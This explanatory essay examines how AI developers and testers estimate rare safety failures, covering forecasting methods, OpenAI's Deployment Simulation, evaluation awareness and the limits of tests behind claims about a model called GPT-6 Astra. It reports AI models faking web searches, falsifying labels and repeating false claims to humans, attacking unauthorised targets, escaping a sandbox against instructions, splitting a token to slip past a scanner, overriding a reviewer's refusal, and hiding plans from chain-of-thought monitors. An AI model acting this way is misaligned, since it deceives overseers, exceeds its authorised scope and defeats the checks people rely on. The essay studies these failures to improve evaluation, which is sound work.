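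The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a standard log-normal curve. The other 28% of forecasts must therefore have missed by a factor of thousands on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was below 0.02.

The direction of the errors matters more for safety. The method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, while the log-normal curve did so 72% of the time. Using 1,000 queries to forecast the overall chance of at least one bad answer, the method was off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the log-normal curve.

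Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test closer to real misuse. They sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that would make the instructions useful. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another test, they gave a model different system prompts and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's average error for the worst system prompt was 5 percentage points.

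The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, and the test and deployment queries came from the same source. The limit on size may be tolerable, since going from a thousand queries to a billion means extending the line further. Using the same source is a more serious limit, because attackers change their queries when they see what works. The forecast is still useful as a warning. If it predicts a serious failure at the planned volume, the developer has a reason to repair the model before anyone sees that failure.

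### Tasks that need several successes

Some dangerous tasks require an agent to pass several milestones in sequence. To set up its own computing infrastructure, for example, an agent might have to get money, rent a server and install software on it. Agents rarely complete the whole task in tests, so testers may start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone and run it a few times from there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what failure in every one of these runs implies about a whole campaign of attempts.

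The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Suppose there are *m* milestones, the agent passes each with the same small probability *p*, and it can make *B* attempts, each at one milestone. When success is rare, the chance that it completes the task is roughly

- *B* × *p*ᵐ if every failure sends it back to the start;
- (*B* × *p*)ᵐ / *m*! if it keeps every milestone it has passed.

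With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the first risk but multiplies the second by 16. An agent that saves its files, notes and accounts between attempts is probably closer to the second case.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a published test in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. A model with an 8.8% success rate at every milestone would have only a 2.5% chance of failing all forty runs. With 97.5% confidence, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is therefore at most 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. If each failure erases all progress, a campaign of up to 169 attempts has at most a 1% chance of success, and a more exact computer calculation raises that limit to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only 10 attempts.

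For larger campaigns, the number of clean runs needed depends heavily on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. To show that a million attempts at a four-milestone task have at most a one-in-10,000 chance of even one success, a developer needs about 1,200 clean runs if a failure erases all progress and about 16 million if it doesn't.

These bounds also require that the agent's chance of passing a milestone never exceeds its success rate in the milestone tests, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. Testers can't confirm this from the milestone tests. An agent may learn from its failed attempts, reach a milestone in a better position than the one the testers set up, or find a route that skips a milestone.

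A shared cause can also make the bound invalid. Suppose the agent finds an administrator password in 5% of campaigns and uses it to pass all four milestones, but passes none in the other campaigns. Separate tests of the milestones could each show a 5% success rate, and multiplying those rates would give a 1 in 160,000 chance of passing all four, even though the agent would do so in 5% of campaigns.

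## Carrying a test rate over to deployment

All of these calculations assume that the failure rate measured in a test also holds in real use. It may not, either because real inputs differ from the test inputs or because the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compare OpenAI's test results with what later happened in ChatGPT. On the company's difficult prompts about hate, GPT-5.1 Thinking gave unsafe answers 15.9% of the time. In real conversations, the rate of such answers was about 400 times lower, at 38 per 100,000. Much of that gap is unsurprising, since few real conversations touch on the subject. It is more worrying that a test can be wrong about whether a new model is safer than the last. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the unsafe rate on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing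 rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's answer to this problem is Deployment Simulation, which it announced in June 2026. It tests a new model on conversations that users have already had with an older one:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
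2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and add any that matter to the list.
4. Freeze the list and the instructions for the grading model, then count how many replies fall into each category. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

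Because the sample is random, the developer doesn't need to correct the forecast for how common hard requests are. The last step is just as important because it shows how wrong the forecast was, which the developer can't learn from an ordinary test result.

The method replaces only one reply, so it misses anything that develops as a user and the new model react to each other. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns. Their ChatGPT data also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If people who want to misuse the model prefer temporary chats, the forecast will be too low for them.

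### How good the forecasts were

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 categories, 11 for disallowed content such as hate or extremism and 9 for behaviour such as lying about tools or inventing facts. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real outcomes, but made those for the earlier releases in hindsight.

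The main result is how often the simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common with the new model. Across three releases, the rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation was right about the direction in 12 of them (92%), and OpenAI's difficult prompts were right in 7 (54%).

The simulation's advantage comes from a small part of only thirteen cases. The five cases that it alone predicted correctly were all in the extremism or violent wrongdoing categories. The difficult prompts had found no extremism failures in any of the models, so they predicted no change, and Williams and colleagues counted that as a miss three times. Without the extremism cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 out of 10. That still favours the simulation, but it is much weaker evidence than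 the overall 92% against 54%.

For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance. Because a developer learns whether a change was large only after release, it can't know beforehand whether a forecast of "better" belongs to the reliable group.

The forecasts of actual rates were often close. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 6.7 or 15.

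A forecaster could use much less compute by assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation would beat this baseline, but the data did not support it. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). One reason is that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, so the old rate was hard to beat. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8.

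Three categories largely determined that average. For lying about tools, the simulation's forecast of 198 per 100,000 was close to the real rate of 207, while the old rate was only 65. For invented facts, the old rate of 268 was much closer to the real 322 than the simulation's 127. The third category, calculator hacking, had the worst forecast in the study. Even without it, the old rate would still be slightly more accurate on average, so the hypothesis would still fail.

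Reusing the previous model's real rate as the forecast amounts to predicting no change, so it cannot show a partial improvement. It is still a useful check on whether a forecast is roughly the right size, so a developer that publishes a simulated rate should print that real rate next to it.

The forecasting record also shows how much a result can depend on when the researchers fixed their analysis. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. On 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes, they replaced these with forecasts from a more realistic version of the simulation. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the comparison figures, both of which had made their method look better.

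| Forecasts | Against the old rate | Against the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before release did not significantly beat either alternative.

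### The calculator-hacking miss

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's real rate was 11.0, so the simulation predicted a large improvement, but the rate roughly tripled.

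An upper bound would not have revealed this error, because the bound allows only for random variation in the sample of conversations, and the error had another cause. If the forecast came from 100,000 simulated replies, it was based on one or two flags, and the 95% upper bound would be at most about 6 per 100,000. The real rate was more than five times that.

Williams and colleagues looked for the cause by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in deployment, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. They also compared this run with the original, which used conversations from GPT-5.2, to measure how much the change in conversations mattered. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main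 fault was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one ChatGPT uses, and they say they have since fixed it.

That is encouraging, because a developer can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask next year. But a developer reporting a forecast still needs to include its past forecast errors as well as the sampling interval. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, a typical error would mean a real rate of about 15, and an error like the one for calculator hacking would mean a rate of about 210.

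The date of the sample also matters. In the typical category, the rate varied more while one model was deployed than between that model and the next, although changes to OpenAI's system prompts may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period and now think the most recent conversations would have been better.

### New and rare failures

The search for new behaviours in step 3 has succeeded once. When the researchers ran it on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which it would have flagged before the real release. They ran a similar search on about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies and found nothing new. They conclude that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, a rate at which it would appear about 20 times in the sample. This assumes that the search never misses a behaviour that appears ten or more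 times, and one past success is weak evidence for that.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and describes it as a complement to adversarial testing. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

Outsiders also have no access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates, which is good for data that old. For behaviour connected with tools and long-running work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and agents do much of their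 damage through tools.

### GPT-6 Astra on past coding tasks

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chat. An agent may call hundreds of tools, and each result depends on files and servers that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tool results, using the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool results. In an experiment with GPT-5.5, a judge model tried to tell simulated work from real work. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

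OpenAI ran Astra on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those are rates of 0.063% and 0.135% of tasks, a ratio of 0.47, or 53% fewer flags for Astra. Milder flags, at severity 1 or 2, fell by only 30%, from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra.

If the two counts are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio is

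0.47 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/34 + 1/73))

which runs from about 0.31 to 0.70. Astra's true rate could therefore be less than a third of Sol's or more than two-thirds of it, but equal rates are very unlikely.

The counts are probably not independent, because both models did the same tasks, so a paired analysis would be better. Let *b* be the number of tasks with a flag for Astra only and *c* the number with a flag for Sol only. The square root then becomes

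√((*b* + *c*) / (34 × 73))

If no task was flagged for both models, *b* + *c* is 107 and the interval is the same as before. If 20 tasks were flagged for both, *b* + *c* would be 67 and the interval would narrow to about 0.34 to 0.64. OpenAI reports the two totals but not the overlap, so readers have to use the wider interval. Even that interval would be too narrow if many tasks came from the same employee or project.

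The ratio of the two models' rates will probably carry over to real use better than the rates themselves. If the simulated tools are slightly unrealistic in a way that suppresses misbehaviour, both rates will be too low, and some of the error will cancel in the ratio. It won't cancel if the fault affects one model more than the other. The judge model mistook Astra's simulated work for the real version 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was good but still recognisable.

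Neither model received a flag at severity 4, the level for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/54,218, or about one task in 18,000. A million similar tasks could include up to about 55 such cases, which is a lot for the most serious level.

Even this bound depends on the monitor detecting severity-4 cases. OpenAI says the monitor has assigned this level only to false alarms and to artificial cases built to test it, so nobody knows how often it would catch a real one. The monitor also judges a model's intentions largely from the model's chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to write incriminating things there. If Astra never wrote down a plan, the monitor could easily rate the case as less severe or fail to flag it.

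### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2. They gave a separate copy of the model the full transcript and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was under an alignment test, and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

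| Source of the transcripts | Called a test when asked | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The model can barely distinguish the simulated conversations from real ones, but it recognizes the ordinary alignment tests nearly every time. When the copy explained its answers, it mostly cited obvious features such as exam-style questions.

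The scheming tests in the table come from the anti-scheming study that OpenAI and Apollo Research published in September 2025. Training in that study cut the rate of covert actions from over 10% to under 1%. If it also made the models better at recognising tests, some of the drop could come from that instead of better behaviour.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate of covert actions changed when the researchers inserted thoughts about being tested into the models' reasoning or removed them. Editing the reasoning is a better check of whether awareness matters than comparing runs in which the model happened to mention a test with runs in which it didn't. Those runs may also differ in other ways, such as how long the model thought or how strange the task looked. The experiment shows that awareness can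 affect covert behaviour, but how much of the fall it explains also depends on how often the models recognised the tests before and after training.

Other evidence on cause and effect is mixed. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which testers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. But Donnelly and colleagues cite Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements of awareness in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. The effect probably differs between models and tests, so a developer can't use a correction factor from someone else's experiment.

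Awareness of being tested can also make a test rate too high. OpenAI points out that a model may act carelessly because it believes it is in a toy environment where nothing matters. Without further experiments, a reader who sees that a model recognised a test can't tell whether to adjust the failure rate up or down.

A more realistic test environment helps only up to a point. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an improved environment that models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment when doing ordinary tasks. They could still pick out the alignment tests when asked, because the tasks themselves looked like tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was.

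A test for misbehaviour has to tempt the model with a neat opportunity to misbehave, but such opportunities are rare in ordinary work, so their presence reveals the test. Deployment Simulation avoids this by using real tasks, but temptations are then as rare as they are in real life, and 54,218 tasks yield only 34 serious flags.

### Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage in six environments. In one, Astra had to label data for a simulated research project about the welfare of AI models. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs.

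The fall from Sol to Astra is clearly large, even though Sol had only 100 runs. The 95% intervals are roughly 27% to 46% for Sol and 0.10% to 0.27% for Astra. But all 10,000 of Astra's runs repeated one task, so they measure its rate on that task precisely and give very little information about its rate on others.

Apollo also ran 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of models. Astra falsified no labels in these runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the failure rate. If the explanation had made no difference, the chance of all 17 failures falling in the baseline runs would be less than one in 100 million. Perhaps stating the consequences made Astra more careful. The explanation may also have made it more obvious that somebody cared about the labels and might check them. When Apollo asked follow-up questions about the falsified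 labels, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or held back a correction.

In 41.1% of samples at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at "xhigh". Apollo could not see Sol's chain of thought, so it has no comparable figure for Sol, the model whose failure rate it used as the baseline.

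Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned. It cited the high awareness and the short testing period of three days, with access to the chain of thought on only two of them. Some arithmetic shows why this conclusion is reasonable even after a fall of more than 99%.

### Recomputing the rate without the aware runs

A simple sensitivity analysis is to exclude every run in which the model wrote that it was being tested and recompute the failure rate on the rest. If the rate barely changes, stated awareness probably doesn't explain the result.

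OpenAI did this for the coding tasks. Astra had stated awareness in 9.6% of them and Sol in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models, so Astra seems to have noticed something odd fairly often. When OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model had stated awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol, compared with 53% on all tasks. OpenAI was right to apply the same filter to both models, because dropping tasks for Astra alone would have meant comparing the models on different tasks.

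Filtering out the tasks in which a model mentions a test may make both models look safer than they are. Those tasks may be the strangest and most tempting ones, so removing them would leave an easier set.

For Apollo's labelling task, OpenAI does not say how many of the 17 failures came with a statement of awareness, so readers can compute only a worst case. Suppose that Astra never falsifies labels when it recognises the test, and let *a* be the share of runs in which it does. All the failures then come from the remaining runs, and the failure rate in those is

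0.17% / (1 − *a*)

| Share of runs in which Astra recognises the test | Failure rate in the other runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17% |
| 41.1% (stated, "xhigh" setting) | 0.29% |
| 50.6% (stated, maximum setting) | 0.34% |
| 90% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 17% |
| 99.5% | 34% |

If Astra recognises the test only in the runs where it says so, its failure rate at most doubles, to 0.34%, which is still about a hundred times lower than Sol's on this task. For awareness to explain the entire improvement, Astra would have to recognise the test in about 99.5% of runs.

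That break-even share follows from a general rule. Let *p₀* be the old model's failure rate and *p₁* the new one's. Recognition could account for the whole improvement if it stopped the new model from failing in a share of runs equal to

1 − *p₁* / *p₀*

This is the relative reduction, which is 53% for the coding tasks and more than 90% for the anti-scheming study. A larger improvement is therefore harder to explain away, provided the model recognises the test in only some of its runs.

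The table of GPT-5.2's results casts doubt on that condition. When asked, a copy of that older model identified 99.99% of the scheming transcripts as tests. An awareness level of 99.5% in a somewhat similar test is therefore conceivable, which justifies Apollo's caution. However, Sol is a later model than GPT-5.2 and could presumably identify such tests too, yet it falsified labels in 36% of runs. Being able to recognise a test evidently does not guarantee good behaviour in it. Astra most likely really is better than Sol at this task, but we cannot tell by how much from the two rates.

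### Awareness that the model does not state

The recomputed rate is accurate only if the record of which runs were aware is accurate, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Donnelly and colleagues report figures from UK AISI, which asked two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus after each interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified the tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time. However, the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, so a developer that tracked only these mentions would have reported that awareness was falling.

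Asking afterwards is also an imperfect measure, because the question may prompt the model to notice something it had missed. The stated rate is best treated as a lower bound on awareness, and the rate when asked as a sign of what the model can recognise.

Another approach is to look inside the model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple detectors on the internal activations of six open-weight models. In every model, the detector at the best layer told test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. But the models almost never mentioned a test in their output, and the detector's score for a prompt was only weakly correlated with whether they did (below 0.19 in all six models). Such an internal signal may also reflect the style of the prompt, since a maths problem looks different from a chat whether or not the model draws any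 conclusion from the difference.

Researchers can check such detectors only on runs where they know whether the model recognised the test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. They then tried three families of detection methods on its activations, without giving the methods the symbol's meaning. None consistently beat chance, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues. Developers can't yet use these methods to certify that a low failure rate came from runs in which the model didn't suspect a test.

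Checking the forecast after release gives some information that no test before release can, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will fail more often in real use than forecast. Other things can cause the same gap, as calculator hacking showed, so the developer first has to simulate the new model on its own real conversations to see how much of the gap comes from the environment. The developer also learns the answer only after users have had the model for some weeks. For Astra's coding work, the forecast to check is about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks.

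## Where the tests stop and the claim goes on

The forecast of one serious flag in 1,600 tasks applies only to coding work by OpenAI's own staff. According to the AI news site Transformer, OpenAI launched Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", a claim that is not limited to coding or to internal use. Even if a developer measures every failure rate correctly, its public claims can be much broader than its tests.

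Coverage is the set of conditions the tests represent, as against those the claim is about. The two can differ along five lines:

| Line | A true result | A claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | The model never attacked a server planted in the test. | The model stays within its authorised scope. |
| Settings | The model accepted every refusal in simulated office work. | The model accepts refusals. |
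| Version and configuration | The standard model scored below a danger threshold. | So does a product that runs the model many times and picks the best answer. |
| Users and attackers | Automated attackers rarely got harmful help. | Malicious people will rarely get it. |
| Length of use | The model stayed in its sandbox for half an hour. | The model stays in its sandbox. |

More trials of the same kind would lower the upper bound on the failure rate in the middle column, but they would not support the claim in the right column.

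### Astra's tests without failures

At launch, OpenAI reported that Astra had no failures on two tests that Sol had failed. One used ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model must break into a vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden text string, the flag. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag as a honeypot in the systems around the test, for example behind a security hole in an internal package registry. The registry was not an authorised target, but it was about as hard to break into as an easier ExploitGym problem. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypots in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, although it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time, so it had reason to look for a shortcut in nearly every run.

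In the other test, a reviewing model called Auto-review had just refused to let the agent run a command. Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

These results are evidence of better behaviour. OpenAI built the Auto-review test after Astra's training finished, and says it did not build training tasks to imitate the honeypots. But the honeypot test covers only two planted services, during unusually hard hacking problems. A reader who concludes that Astra respects boundaries in general has to assume that it treats a customer database or a colleague's account as it treated those two services.

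*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions that assumption. OpenAI designed the honeypot test in response to a July 2026 incident in which its agents, while working on ExploitGym, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The post points out that Astra's improvement was total on this test but only two- to threefold in more realistic work, such as the office tasks. It argues that this pattern is hard to explain unless OpenAI fixed the failures it knew about and left the underlying tendency in place.

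Another plausible explanation is that the model has better judgement, which might well help more with avoiding a flagrant violation, such as breaking into a server, than with the office tasks, many of which had ambiguous instructions. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester would need a test involving a flagrant violation that looks less like the Hugging Face attack. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes fairly close.

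### UK AISI's supply-chain test

In a supply-chain attack, an attacker puts malicious code into software that the real target depends on. AISI placed Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models produced all the tool results, so nothing real was at risk, and AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra acted against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. This fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

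Later in September, AISI published higher figures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports completed attack rates of 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. In AISI's technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) explain that the card's results came from an earlier version of the test, in which Astra could more easily tell that the environment was simulated. AISI then gave the simulating model tools for details it had been getting wrong, told it to correct mistakes that the tested model noticed, and allowed it more turns to do so.

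The 12% and the 29.2% therefore come from two versions of a test, and the difference doesn't mean that Astra got worse during September. Souly and colleagues do not explain the rise. The rise counts slightly against the most reassuring interpretation, that Astra attacked only because it knew the targets were fake. If that were so, a more convincing simulation should have produced fewer attacks. But other things also changed, and Astra still sometimes cited the simulation as a reason to go ahead.

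The effect of clearer instructions also looks smaller in the later version. AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios Astra had failed most often, and completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). If the sentence reduced the 29.2% rate by the same proportion, about 4.6% of runs would still end in an attack, more than ten times the 0.4% in the system card. This estimate is rough because it rests on four failures, but it is enough to show that "2 out of 500" shouldn't be reported as "Astra obeys clear instructions".

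The tests also disagree about which model is safer:

| Test, without cyber safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both tests give an agent a very hard hacking problem and count how often it attacks something it was not authorised to attack. Sol is far worse on one and Astra on the other, so a developer that ran only one test could have judged either model to be the worse one, depending on the test. Differences in skill may explain part of the reversal. Many runs ended while the model was still trying to create a fake identity, which required getting through simulated CAPTCHAs, so a less capable model could be just as willing to attack and still complete fewer attacks. Souly and colleagues treat all the rates as lower bounds for this reason.

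The 29% rate at which Astra attacked open-source projects applies to AISI's test scenarios, not to security work in general. AISI wrote those scenarios to elicit this behaviour and thinks OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of it. In the ten most troublesome scenarios, Astra requested permission in 82% of runs, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and treated that as approval in 44%. The rate might be much lower if a person were there to say no.

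AISI based the test on real incidents, including one of its own from July, when it was comparing two practice networks. It used seven models in 122 runs and gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools. OpenAI reports 19 events in which agents went beyond the exercise, two by Sol and the rest by another company's models. The prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, and AISI intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks. A test that spells out every boundary would not cover a situation like this, where the agent has to infer a boundary.

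### The amended system card

On 9 September 2026, six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the card's alignment section. It clarified which tests it had built after training and how the honeypots related to the Hugging Face attack, and expanded the limitations. OpenAI now cautions in the card that observing no failures "does not establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings". It advises reading the results that show zero failures alongside the failures that remain, the signs that Astra recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring.

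The change log doesn't include a reason, so what prompted the change is unknown. Critics had already made similar points. The LessWrong post was online by 5 September. By 8 September, the security company Socket had published *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, in which it complained that the launch announcement left out AISI's findings. Neither the timing nor the overlap shows that OpenAI was responding to the critics.

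The amendment narrowed some claims but not the summary at the top of the card, which still describes Astra as "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope". That is true of OpenAI's own tests, but the same document reports AISI's 12%. The sentence would be accurate if it began with "In our tests".

### Runs longer than the test

OpenAI had encountered problems with long-running tasks two months before Astra's launch. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access.

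One failure came during a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and made the submission. Earlier models had given up, so their clean records were partly due to low persistence. A half-hour test of the new model would probably have recorded no escape either.

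In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access token. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never processed the whole token. A test that judges each action separately could pass every step of such a run.

Long runs also differ in kind from a series of short ones. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, so the chance of a violation can rise as the work goes on. If it does, a developer that extrapolates from the failure rate in the first ten minutes to ten hours will get too low a figure, however many ten-minute trials it ran.

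Test length also matters when measuring capabilities. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra took over a simulated company network in every run it completed, while Sol failed every time. Astra's median time was 42.6 hours, so a test with a 40-hour limit would have missed at least half of its successes.

### The tested model and the product

The version on sale may differ from the one tested. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive option, but the system card covered only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author objected that they could find no public safety tests of Pro, even though it was probably the best system in the world for several risky kinds of work, including biological research. They had noticed a similar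 gap with GPT-5.2 Pro after they ran it on a biology benchmark by mistake and it scored unexpectedly high.

A commenter replied that Pro models probably use the same underlying model, plus software that collects several attempts and selects the best. On this view, tests of the underlying model should already show that it is safe inside any such software, even an attacker's, so Pro needs no card of its own. Mahajan and the co-author accepted that Pro probably worked this way. They also added a correction that the gap went back at least to o3-pro, an earlier model, but they stood by their call for independent tests.

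The reply is sound only if the original tests allowed for repeated attempts. If a model completes a dangerous task 10% of the time, software that makes eight independent attempts and always recognises a success will complete it 57% of the time. OpenAI has acted on this concern before, when it tested the Pro version of GPT-5 on biology because the standard version was close to the High threshold and extra computing power could raise the score. AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability.

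For GPT-5.4, the practical stakes were smaller than the post's title suggests. OpenAI already treated the model as High in biology and cybersecurity, so a better score from Pro couldn't have moved it into that level. A Pro score could have shown how close the system was to Critical, or to High in AI self-improvement, but readers had no way to find out. The title also overstates the evidence, because the authors found no public tests of Pro, and OpenAI may have run tests without publishing them.

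Outside testers need access before release, so they often work on an unfinished version. Apollo Research tested what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. That description may well be accurate, but late training can change behaviour. The developer can check for changes by repeating part of the test on the final version. Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of Apollo's runs, so if the rate is unchanged, 1,000 runs of the released model should produce one or two false labels. Ten would be a clear sign that the earlier result no longer applied.

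An evaluation can test the right version of a model with the wrong settings. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on its health benchmarks because it had misconfigured the original runs.

### Attackers and defenders

A test's results depend on which attackers the tester chooses, or which targets if the model is the one attacking. OpenAI's automated jailbreak tests use attacking models with a fixed number of attempts. These tests are useful for comparing Astra with Sol, but a patient group of people who share successful prompts could do better than the attacking models.

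When the model is the attacker, the defences matter just as much. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong review of the system card, quotes the card's summary of tests by the security company Irregular. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The shorter claim "Astra can't break into hardened systems" would have been contradicted by December, when AISI reported that Astra had taken over its simulated company network, which AISI also describes as hardened. The two findings don't conflict, because the targets and budgets were different. OpenAI had not relied on Irregular's narrower result and had already classified Astra as Critical.

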